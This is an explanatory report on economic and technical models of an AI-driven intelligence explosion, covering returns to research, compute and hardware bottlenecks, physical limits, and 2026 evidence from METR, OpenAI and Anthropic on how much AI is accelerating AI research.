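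Eth and Davidson began with the computer vision estimate of 1.4 and added a rough figure for algorithms in general. The median type of algorithm became 28% more efficient each year on large problems, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year, which suggests an r of about 4. They advise particular caution with this estimate.

Eth and Davidson then raised their estimate of r for two reasons. First, the vision data leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, such as better prompts and additional tools. The AI company Anthropic informally estimated these gains at about three times a year, similar to the gains from better training algorithms, so including them might double r. Second, counting new abilities as well as lower costs might double it again. They settled on a range of 1 to 4.

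Finally, they lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had ever more computing power for their experiments, while the machines in this scenario have a fixed amount. They gave a 30% to 60% probability that progress would keep accelerating if AI took over all AI research, hardware stayed fixed and people did not intervene. They were reluctant to give a number because they feared readers would put too much weight on it.

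A range from half the threshold to twice the threshold leaves the question open, and the probability reflects that. The adjustments, each about a factor of two, are judgements rather than measurements, and any one of them could move r across the threshold. The vision estimate also concerns the compute needed to train a model, whereas the loop depends on how many copies can run at once, and so on the compute needed to run each copy. OpenAI found that for image recognition the compute needed for training had halved every 16 months and the compute needed for running had halved every 15 months, but nobody knows whether the two rates will be as close for AI systems that do research.

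Eth and Davidson give an example in which the first doubling takes one month. At r = 3, the next doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. At r = 0.7, they take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, which still improves the software about 30-fold in less than a year. They compare that with AI's recent yearly progress from hardware and software combined. Progress that is slowing could therefore still feel as fast as it does today, with systems that can already do all the research.

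Eth and Davidson acknowledge that these timings ignore crowding. With r at 3, lowering λ from 1 to 0.5 to account for crowding increases the total time for all the doublings from about 81 days to about 145. At r = 0.7, the same change reduces the slowdown, so each doubling takes 16% longer than the last instead of 35%. Like Solomonoff, Eth and Davidson expect crowding to affect machines less than people.

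### How far the acceleration could go

However high r is at first, it has to fall eventually, because there is a limit to how good a program fixed hardware can run. Forethought argues that this limit may be distant. If a human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, a person uses about 10^24 operations in thirty years of growing up and learning. The largest AI training runs in early 2025 used close to a hundred times as many. A program that learned as efficiently as a person would need only about a hundredth of that computation, and there is no reason to think that human learning is the most efficient possible. The estimate for the brain is very uncertain.

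The later model by Davidson and Houlden combines r with the initial speed-up from automating research, the strength of crowding, and the distance to the limits of software. Forethought used it to estimate that more than three years of progress would probably fit into less than one year. The Forethought paper illustrates a millionfold improvement with an example from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt. A company that began with 30,000 machine researchers, each as good as a top expert and thinking 30 times as fast as a human, might end up with 30 million that think 120 times as fast as a human and are far more capable than any expert.

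Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say they put little faith in its exact numbers. The distance to the limits is the least certain input, because the estimate came from asking various people how much room for improvement they saw. In a discussion of the Forethought paper, one of them agreed with a critic that the range should have been much wider, which would make extremely large explosions more likely than in the published results. Extending the range downward would also allow for more explosions that end early.

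### Rising difficulty with a delay

Jones's equation lets every improvement help with research at once. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, adds the time it takes to build a better system, and asks whether a small improvement grows or fades as it passes around the loop. His answer depends on a single number:

R = χ × a / σ

Here a is the gain in research productivity that a small improvement in AI would bring if researchers could use all of it. The factor χ (chi) is the share of that gain left after testing, integration and deployment in the next system, and σ (sigma) is the rate at which further progress gets harder. An improvement grows from one cycle to the next if R is above 1 and fades if R is below 1.

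If none of each gain is lost, a corresponds to λ in Jones's equation and σ to β, so R equals r. Because of the factor χ, an organisation can fall below the threshold even if its AI systems are very good at research. For example, if r is 1.2, losing a fifth of each gain to slow reviews or failed deployments reduces R to 0.96.

The delay doesn't change whether R is above 1, but it limits how fast an improvement can grow. Each trip around the loop multiplies the improvement by at most R. With R at 1.2 and a delay of six months, it can grow by no more than 44% a year, however much money and computing power a company adds. In Burtsev's basic model, extra resources speed up progress without changing R. Fast progress therefore doesn't prove that AI is driving its own improvement, and a loop whose R has just risen above 1 may look like ordinary progress for some time.

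Burtsev also assumes that each research approach has a limit. As AI gets closer to it, σ rises without bound, so R falls below 1 and the acceleration ends. A new approach can move the limit and start another burst. In his simulations, progress without feedback takes 24 years to get halfway to the limit and 96 years to get four-fifths of the way. With weak feedback that never pushes R above 1, progress reaches the four-fifths mark 22 years earlier. With the strongest feedback he tried, it reaches the halfway mark after 4.5 years and the four-fifths mark after just under five.

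He set the 24 years to match expert surveys and chose the feedback strengths to produce different kinds of behaviour, so the simulated dates are not forecasts. His 22-year example still shows that a feedback loop can matter a great deal without ever sustaining itself.

The model also covers companies that learn from one another. If two laboratories each have an R of 0.7 from their own work, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's improvements, their combined R is 1.1. That is above the threshold of 1, which neither would reach alone, so improvements grow as they pass back and forth. R measured inside one company could therefore be below 1 while R for the whole industry was above it.

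## Experiments, chip factories, money and physical limits

In the version of Jones's equation that modellers use for AI, computing power is used only to run the machine researchers. AI companies also need it for experiments, in which they train trial models to see whether an idea works. If better software let a company run a hundred times as many researchers on its existing chips, it would have many more ideas but no extra chips for testing them.

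### More thinking with the same experiments

Economists call two inputs substitutes if plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and complements if it can't. The elasticity of substitution, s, measures this. When labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to computation, a company minimising its costs raises its ratio of computation to labour by s%. The inputs are substitutes if s is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

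The table shows how a laboratory's effective research effort changes when thinking grows and experiments stay constant. The two inputs have equal weight, and all values start at 1.

| Elasticity of substitution (s) | 10 times the thinking | 100 times the thinking | 1 million times the thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 250,000 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | just under 2 |
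| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) worked out what the elasticity, s, means for software that improves itself on fixed hardware. If s is above 1, growth still accelerates only if r, the returns to research, is above 1, as it would without a shortage of experiments. If s is below 1, research effort has an upper limit, and growth can keep accelerating only if discoveries get easier as technology advances. If they did, human researchers could have caused an explosion without any machines, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

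At exactly 1, the outcome depends on the weight of each input. In the accelerating case from the last section, λ was 0.6 and β was 0.5. If thinking and experiments have equal weight, only half of λ counts, so the effective r falls from 1.2 to 0.6.

To estimate s, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computation became much cheaper relative to wages over that period, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. This gave an s of 2.58, which makes thinking and computation strong substitutes.

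They then repeated the calculation with experiments in place of raw computation, counting only experiments close in size to a company's largest models. Those models have grown so quickly that the price of one experiment has risen faster than wages, yet companies have spent a growing share of their money on such experiments. This version gave an s of −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero, the bottom row of the table. Better algorithms would not relieve this shortage, because they make the computation available for experiments go further but raise the standard of the largest models by the same proportion.

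The data cannot show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu did not know how much computation the companies used for research, so they relied on a news report that OpenAI had spent a third as much on research computation as on training in 2024. They applied that ratio to every company and year, which holds constant the number of near-frontier experiments, one of the two inputs in the second version. The staff figures include people who do no research, and some of the wage figures come from job advertisements.

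The first version has better data but is less secure than the figure of 2.58 suggests. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computation differently, s fell below the threshold to 0.89, although they describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar. They also point out that allowing for the size of the largest models completely changed the estimate, which should not have happened if raw computation were the right thing to count. A year later, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) still called the evidence on computation mixed.

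Much depends on how well small experiments predict large ones. A laboratory that can learn what it needs from trials a thousandth of the full size can run a thousand times as many with the same computing power. A fixed gain of this kind doesn't affect whether growth accelerates. But if machine researchers kept getting better at designing small trials and extrapolating from them, their reasoning would replace some of the computation used for experiments.

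### Gains that appear only at scale

Small trials can also mislead. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the inventions behind the gains in algorithmic efficiency between 2012 and 2023, which Ho's 2024 study had put at about 22,000-fold. They replaced one component at a time in a small modern transformer with an older version and measured how much more computation the model needed for the same performance. Most replacements made less than a twofold difference. Together, the improvements they tested made the model 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the design that transformers replaced. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7.

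The missing gains seem to come from inventions that, like the transformer, help large models more than small ones. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated from trials at several sizes and estimated that switching from LSTMs to transformers multiplied efficiency by roughly 77 at the computing levels of 2017 and by 352 at those of 2023. A better rule for dividing computation between larger models and more training data multiplied it by another 3.7. Together, these two changes account for 88% of the doublings in the total efficiency gain they could reconstruct, which was about 3,360-fold. At a small, fixed scale of 10^16 operations, they estimated a total gain of only about 20-fold, or 31% a year.

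The yearly rate of algorithmic progress can therefore depend on which older design is used for comparison and on whether computation is growing. Suppose developers train the same kind of transformer every year with more computation. Its efficiency relative to an LSTM improves by about 63% a year, but its efficiency relative to an earlier transformer stays the same because the design hasn't changed. If computation stopped growing, the yearly improvement over the LSTM would stop too.

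Past measurements of algorithmic progress therefore include gains that software improving itself on fixed hardware would not get, so estimates of r based on those measurements may be too high. Fixed hardware would also make the next invention harder to recognise, because an idea that helps only at large scale can look useless in a small trial. Gundlach and colleagues note that a company might even reject an algorithm because it does worse than rival algorithms at every size the company can afford to test.

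Algorithmic progress could continue even if a company's growth stopped at today's scale. The company would still have enormous machines, and a new design suited to that scale could bring a large gain at once. But its old inventions would no longer automatically become more valuable.

The extrapolation also goes far beyond the models tested. The largest had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), which is tiny by present standards, and the result is sensitive to small errors in the measured slopes. The study stops in 2023, before most of the work on reasoning models, and includes no experiments on training data, where Ho suspects much of the recent progress lies.

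### Three loops with different delays

If software on fixed hardware cannot sustain an acceleration, AI systems might also improve the hardware. Forethought distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI systems could write better AI software, design better chips, or control robots that build more chip factories.

| Loop | Work that machines would take over | Main delay | Chance that the loop accelerates by itself |
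|---|---|---|---|
| Software | All research and engineering at AI companies | About 3 months to train a leading model | about 50% |
| Chip technology | All research and design at chip companies and their suppliers | Months to adapt factories, and about a year to make as many new chips as already exist | about 65% |
| Chip production | All labour in building and running chip factories, including mining and transport | Years to build a factory | about 80% |

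Forethought puts the chance that software and chip technology would accelerate together at about 75%, and the chance for all three loops at about 90%. These estimates assume no human interference, such as regulation or war. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) present the analysis in a companion paper, *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* They call it a rough research note and warn that they are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions.

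The slowest loops have the best chance of accelerating. For chip technology, this is because past research had an r of about five, well above most estimates for AI software. That figure came from doubling every input to hardware research, including laboratories and equipment. Doubling only the thinking would achieve less, and returns should fall as chips approach physical limits, so Forethought expects a lower r, though probably still above 1.

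The argument for chip production hardly depends on research. If robots can build robots, factories and power plants, then doubling the number of robots doubles how much they can build. That alone gives exponential growth, and any improvement in the robots makes it faster than exponential. Scarce minerals could take increasing work to extract, but Forethought points out that innovation has more than made up for such shortages in the past. The argument assumes that robots can do every job in the supply chain, and robotics has been one of the slower fields of AI.

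A feedback loop that yields a large gain per cycle can produce slower growth than one that yields a small gain, if its cycles take longer. A 20% gain every three months compounds to roughly a doubling in a year, whereas a doubling every three years amounts to 26% a year. So computing hardware could well accelerate, with each doubling coming sooner than the last, and still make little difference for years.

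Forethought describes three ways this might happen. In the gradual version, software and chip design are too weak to speed up progress, so acceleration depends on robots and factories. Progress starts at about its 2020 to 2024 pace and becomes extremely fast much later. In the bumpy version, software improves about a thousandfold in a burst, then stalls until hardware catches up. In the rapid version, software improves at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting systems find ways to shorten the delays in making chips before the first burst ends.

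The rapid version needs factories that multiply much faster than any do now. Forethought uses fruit flies to show that this is not absurd. A pair can become about two hundred adults in eight days, each with a new brain, so their total computing power roughly doubles every day. But a fly's brain can't run arbitrary software, as Forethought admits, and a chip factory depends on thousands of specialised suppliers, so the example is weak evidence about how quickly robots could copy a modern chip industry.

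### Output that buys computation

Another feedback loop involves money. AI raises economic output, people spend part of the extra output on computation, and the computation makes AI more capable or more plentiful. This loop can work even if machines do no research.

Investment alone doesn't normally produce ever-faster growth, because each additional machine adds less when there are no additional people to use it. If machines can do the people's work too, this limit no longer applies. The economists Trammell and Korinek reviewed growth models and concluded that fully automating production would dramatically raise the growth rate, even without automated research. Automating research would speed up the change but might not be enough to cause it.

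Growth models like Roodman's usually produce explosive growth once output can buy additional labour, and *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) treats this as a relatively strong argument. The paper also notes that some economists think institutions explain growth better than the number of workers does, in which case a vast artificial workforce would raise growth less than the models suggest.

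Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, combine the economic loop with the research loops. They divide research into sectors that make one another more productive and list the strengths of these effects in a matrix, a square table of numbers. An improvement somewhere in the system leads to a round of further improvements, which leads to another round. Eventually, each round's total improvement is the previous round's multiplied by the matrix's dominant eigenvalue. Growth accelerates without limit if this eigenvalue is above 1.

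Two feedback loops can together accelerate growth even if each would fade by itself, as an example with invented numbers shows. In the first loop, a 1% improvement in AI helps research enough to produce another 0.7% improvement, after allowing for the rising difficulty of discoveries. In the second, a 1% improvement in AI raises economic output by 0.5%, and each 1% of extra output buys enough computation to improve AI by 0.8%, so the loop produces another 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.4%, improvement. Together the loops produce 1.1% for every 1%, so growth accelerates. The eigenvalue is 1.07 rather than 1.1 because the route through the economy takes two steps. If a 1% improvement in AI raised output by only 0.3%, the two loops would produce 0.94%, and the acceleration would die out.

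World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* similarly says that growth explodes if every dollar the economy spends on running AI models ultimately returns more than a dollar of output.

In a simple simulation fitted to recent trends in AI, Davidson and colleagues found that a singularity follows within six years if machines do all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. The simulation starts with software research already fully automated, so it doesn't predict when that will happen. Growth also becomes infinite only if the loops have no minimum generation time, which Ord considers very unlikely. The simulation is more useful for showing that a little automation in the rest of the economy may be enough to push a software loop over the threshold if it is slightly below it.

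### The tasks that remain

The matrix describes an economy at one moment, and its entries can shrink. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones gave the classic reason in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). When tasks are complements, growth depends on the ones that are essential but hard to improve. Farming, for example, became so productive that it now employs only a small share of workers in rich countries, and further progress in it hardly affects total output.

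If s is 0.5 and machines do 95% of an economy's tasks, at no cost and without limit, output is still limited. It rises 20-fold if the people doing the other 5% work as before, and 400-fold if everyone whose tasks have gone to machines moves to the remaining tasks and works equally well there. Either increase would transform the world, but growth would not accelerate forever. In research, the remaining tasks might include judging which questions are worth asking. Cunningham and colleagues call this "taste" and mention it as a possible human bottleneck.

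The limit moves if machines keep taking over more tasks. Automating half of the remaining 5% would double the first figure to 40 and quadruple the second to 1,600. So how fast machines take over the last tasks matters more than how many are left on a given date. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes improvements that make a machine researcher cheaper to run from improvements that reduce the share of tasks only humans can do. When tasks are complementary, the tasks only humans can do soon limit the gains from cheaper machines, and only greater capability removes that limit.

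Aghion, Jones and Jones also derive conditions under which automation produces explosive growth, and the later models build on that work. The disagreement is about whether a few tasks will remain hard to automate for a long time, which cannot be determined from a growth model.

Training data might be another bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues cite some researchers who expect a shortage of high-quality data to hold AI back, but also Ho and his co-authors, who argue that most algorithmic progress has let models get more out of the same data.

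### Power, money and permission

The economic loop assumes that people who want more computation can buy it. If the cost of leading training runs kept rising 3.5-fold a year, a run that costs $100 million today would cost almost $100 trillion after eleven years, which is close to the world's yearly output. Unless AI makes the economy grow much faster, spending has to slow well before then and the trend in computation ends, which is why the economic loop matters so much to the argument.

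Electricity is a more immediate problem. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, the largest AI machine in March 2025 needed about 300 megawatts, and the power needed by leading machines had been doubling every year. If the trend continued, the largest machine of 2030 would need 9 gigawatts, about as much as nine large nuclear reactors produce, and its hardware would cost $200 billion. Companies can spread training over several sites, but they still need the same total power.

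Neighbours and local authorities can also delay or block a data centre, which needs land, a grid connection, planning permission and often water for cooling. People who live nearby can object to the noise or to higher electricity bills, and smarter machines can't shorten a public inquiry unless the people running it agree. Cunningham and colleagues expect that political and regulatory constraints could substantially slow the use of AI even if the technical conditions for self-sustaining acceleration hold.

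These constraints affect the loops unequally. Better software can run in data centres that already have their chips, power and permits, while new factories need all of these in many places at once. Forethought therefore thinks that an explosion that depended on chip production would favour countries that can expand their industry quickly and with few regulatory obstacles, such as China and the Gulf states. An explosion based on software alone would probably happen in the United States, where most of the chips are.

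### How much room physics leaves

Computing hardware also has physical limits that more spending can't change. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat, which is 2.9 × 10^−21 joules at room temperature. An Nvidia H100 chip draws about 700 watts and performs about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so each operation takes about 7 × 10^−13 joules, or 240 million times Landauer's minimum.

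The comparison overstates the remaining room for improvement, because one operation on 16-bit numbers erases many bits. If it erases a few hundred, the possible improvement is about a millionfold, or 20 doublings. Forethought gives the same estimate for chips that approach Landauer's limit.

Chips of the present kind will stop improving much sooner. Forethought puts the remaining gain at about a hundredfold, or seven doublings. In 2023, Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu similarly estimated that silicon chips could become about 200 times as efficient as those of 2023. They added up the least energy such chips must use to switch transistors and send signals along wires, plus the energy lost to leakage. At one doubling every two years, seven doublings would take 14 years and 20 would take 40.

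Landauer's limit applies only to computation that erases information. Reversible computers, which keep enough information to run every step backwards, could in principle use less energy, but nobody has built a practical one. Computing power can also grow without gains in efficiency if people use more chips and more electricity. Forethought estimates that chip production could increase about 100,000-fold with energy captured on Earth, and another billionfold if people captured all the sun's energy.

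In 2000 the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated a physical limit on the speed of computation. A system with a given amount of energy can change from one distinct state to another only so many times a second, and for one kilogram of matter the maximum is about 5 × 10^50 operations a second. The speed of an H100 would have to double nearly 120 times to reach that, though Lloyd's operations are simpler than the multiplications of an AI chip. A computer at the limit would have to turn its whole mass into energy and use all of it for computing, so the number has no engineering value. It shows only that physics sets no nearby limit on speed, and energy, heat and manufacturing will stop progress long before Lloyd's limit matters.

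### Ceilings, near and far

Running out of efficient hardware is one of several ways in which an explosion could end. Ord lists six kinds of ceiling:

- Intelligence itself may have a limit. A perfect reasoner would still have to run experiments to learn about the world, and it could not predict chaotic events far ahead or win a game from a hopeless position.
- Resources may limit intelligence. The solar system has one star, and even a civilisation that spread through the galaxy would gain resources only slowly.
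- The type of hardware may have a limit, as silicon chips do.
- The type of algorithm may have a limit. The best possible neural network could be much worse than the best possible program for the same amount of computation.
- Training data may lack important knowledge, especially things that people know but never put into words.
- The first self-improving systems may have flaws that stall progress before any of these limits matters.

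An intelligence explosion could end far below the limits of intelligence itself. Ord notes that discussions often assume it would stop only at those limits, and then treat the resulting machine as all-knowing or perfectly rational. Two explosions could also end at different levels, depending on the hardware, algorithms and data each started with.

The further away the ceiling is, the longer progress can accelerate and the faster it gets. In the table, the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Without a ceiling, infinitely many doublings would take ten years in total. The first two rows use the hardware estimates above. The third uses Forethought's rough estimate that software could become a trillion times more efficient. This assumes that the first human-level AI will need 100,000 times as much computation to train as a person uses to learn,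 and that software could then become about ten million times as efficient as the brain.

| Distance to the ceiling | Doublings | Time to reach it | Length of the last doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100-fold | 7 | 5.2 years | 6 months |
| 1 million-fold | 20 | 8.8 years | 7 weeks |
| 1 trillion-fold | 40 | 9.9 years | 6 days |

With the nearest ceiling, progress never exceeds about twice its starting speed. The most distant ceiling adds only about a year to the second case, but the technology improves another millionfold in that year.

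A ceiling slows growth before the technology reaches it. If crowding works as it does in Ord's population example, the percentage growth rate falls in proportion to the space already used, so it is a tenth lower when the technology reaches a tenth of its maximum. If the ceiling is a hundred times the starting level, that happens after a tenfold rise, halfway through the doublings. If the ceiling is a trillion times the starting level, it happens after about 37 of the 40 doublings, so for nearly all of them the growth curve would look much the same as if there were no ceiling.

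## Measuring the feedback in AI research today

Whether AI progress has begun to speed itself up depends on quantities that AI companies could, in principle, measure. Cunningham and colleagues combine them into one number, the strength of the feedback loop:

loop strength = return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to algorithmic efficiency

The return to research is r, which other economists have tried to estimate from past software. The other two terms are elasticities. One measures how much research effort grows when AI becomes more capable, and the other measures how much more capable AI becomes when its algorithms improve. As in the earlier models, the threshold is 1. Above it, progress accelerates even if nobody adds staff or chips. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration.

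### The 15% threshold

They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort both seem to have roughly tripled each year. They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and estimate the last term at about 6.5 using Epoch AI's data on how scores rise with training computation. At that value, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points.

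The loop then reaches a strength of 1 if each extra point raises research effort by 1/6.5, or about 15%. At that rate, 4.5 points double research effort, which, with a return of 1, doubles efficiency again. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

Nobody has measured that gain directly. Cunningham and colleagues estimated it from reports of uplift, meaning how much more people get done with AI than without it. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 alongside its first coding agent, a program that writes, runs and corrects code with little supervision. At the time, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting a fourfold uplift. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet,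 and a fourfold uplift spread over those 16 points is (ln 4)/16, or about 9% a point.

Using 9% instead of 15% gives a loop strength of about 0.56. For the strength to reach 1 over the same 16 points, the uplift would have had to be almost twelvefold.

### How firm the estimate is

The fourfold figure is the weakest part of the calculation. It comes from a staff survey in the technical report on another model, Claude Mythos Preview, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. Cunningham works at METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. In a May review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that a similar staff survey provided little evidence. The review criticised the sample size and the framing of the questions, and noted how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers. In METR's randomised trial in early 2025, experienced programmers thought AI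 had made them about 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer.

METR's 2026 survey of technical workers, also based on self-reports, found gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain over 16 points would be growth of only 4% per point. Even an accurate figure for the gain in people's work would overstate the growth in research effort, because that effort also includes the computation used in experiments.

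The return to research is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues estimate it with the simple ratio of growth rates, the shortcut that was misleading for chess software. The table keeps the 9% estimate and shows how the result changes with other growth rates.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Yearly growth in research effort | Return to research | Gain in effort needed per point | Loop strength |
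|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3 times | 1.0 | 15% | 0.56 |
| 10 times | 3 times | 2.1 | 7% | 1.18 |
| 3 times | 5 times | 0.7 | 23% | 0.38 |
| 10 times | 5 times | 1.4 | 11% | 0.81 |

Ho's best guess for the whole of training is a tenfold change, which alone would push the loop over the threshold. But research effort may also have grown more than threefold. That effort combines staff, experiments and the computation that runs coding agents, each weighted by its share of spending, which companies do not publish. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computation used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must have started at 1% or less, but the report does not give its final level.

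The figure of 6.5 rests on the assumption that better algorithms raise capability as much as an equal increase in training computation does. The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest otherwise, because some algorithms help mainly at large scale.

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is probably not yet strong enough to sustain itself but is getting stronger. Their 9% is an average over more than a year, and they argue that recent gains in capability have helped researchers more than earlier ones. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5, for instance, raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the first eight of the 16 points made staff 20% more productive and the last eight accounted for the rest of the fourfold gain, the recent return would be about 15% a point, very close to the threshold.

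They also cite an Anthropic comparison of decisions made during AI research. Claude models released in 2025 made a better choice than human researchers half the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026.

### What OpenAI's agents do

OpenAI has published figures on how its researchers use agents. In June 2026 the agents worked fewer hours in total than the human staff. By mid-August they worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). Researchers also began asking agents for help with problems they used to take to colleagues. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* mentions a team that stopped holding its human-staffed support sessions.

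Hours are a poor measure of value, since an agent can run all night and produce nothing useful. OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration*, therefore also estimates how often agents finish a task on their own. Between March and October, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success also varied by type of work, with agents completing 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% that involved launching one, and 25% that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

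These rates can change even if the agents do not, because researchers choose which tasks to give them. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work that looks finished can still contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to fix.

OpenAI also asked research staff what they would give up to keep their agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. Someone who considers losing 40% of the team an even trade for keeping the agents implies that the agents make the remaining people about 1.7 times as productive. The question was hypothetical and covered a short period, but the answer suggests a far smaller uplift than Anthropic's surveys do.

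The Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI's specialists, people still came up with most of the key ideas behind the company's latest models. Some of those who work on initial training had developed ideas with an agent, and one said the agent had suggested important ones. The article also reports OpenAI's estimate that, on its own version of the ECI, its best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 for the industry's best models since late 2024. If the two versions are comparable, OpenAI's pace is only 17% faster, despite the enormous growth in agent use.

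### What Anthropic reports

In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to judge which work Claude had led. In the same month Anthropic found that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research and development for a sustained period.

Anthropic has also reported that its engineers each merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a LessWrong post, Thomas Kwa examines what this implies for research. Suppose engineers used to spend half their time coding, and every project needs the same amount of other work as before. Even if coding became instantaneous, they could finish only twice as many projects and so produce only twice as much useful code. An eightfold rise therefore means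 either that the other work has sped up too, or that engineers now write more code for each useful result. As an example of the latter, one commenter said his team could test more product ideas but found good ones about as often as before. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his modelling assumptions and conclusion.

Tests outside the companies give mixed results on how much research AI can do alone. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study by Chenglei Si and co-authors, involving more than 100 researchers, in which AI-generated research ideas earned high ratings relative to human ones. Dhruv Trehan and Paras Chopra had AI systems attempt four research projects autonomously and found weaknesses both in judging what was worth doing and in carrying it out. In developers' own tests, models usually beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem, but they often fail at complex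 debugging.

### METR's investigation at Anthropic

The most important new evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October, METR studied internal data on Anthropic's algorithms, training computation and headcount, along with scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's version of the ECI, growth since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the change. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026)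 reports METR's very uncertain estimate that AI use accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

Anthropic staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people rather than by working autonomously. In informal polls, users of the company's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes this as double what staff had reported with an earlier model a few months before. METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and one person's gain does not carry over to the whole company.

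Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would help others go faster too. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said that AI was speeding up the company's research, though it was "hard to say exactly how much."

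METR's independence also has limits. It accepts no payment for such work, but KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them. METR did find, however, that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration.

The result depends partly on unreleased models. Including them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times to 1.9 times. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could have seen a single jump with Mythos and otherwise no change in pace.

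Anthropic may also have been catching up. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam attributes much of its publicly visible acceleration to a late start. METR warned that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually low, which would make any later speed-up look larger than it was. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR's finding about training computation does not settle this, because Anthropic could also have spent more on staff, data and experiments.

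OpenAI's 17% strengthens the suspicion that Anthropic's history explains part of its doubling. But METR's staff reached their conclusion after seeing the redacted evidence, which covered more than benchmark scores. They had previously thought a large acceleration unlikely, and they still disagreed among themselves after seeing the evidence. An acceleration at Anthropic seems likely, but its size and how much of it AI caused are much less certain.

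The distinction has practical consequences for Anthropic. Its safety policy sets a threshold at which AI has plausibly doubled the pace of progress from the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. In early November, Anthropic said in its stock market listing documents that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, thinks it already has.

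### From faster researchers to faster progress

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much AI would have to help researchers to double the overall pace of progress. Effective compute grows through better algorithms and extra training computation. If the two used to contribute equally, and computation keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the growth of effective compute. If algorithms used to contribute twice as much as computation, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times.

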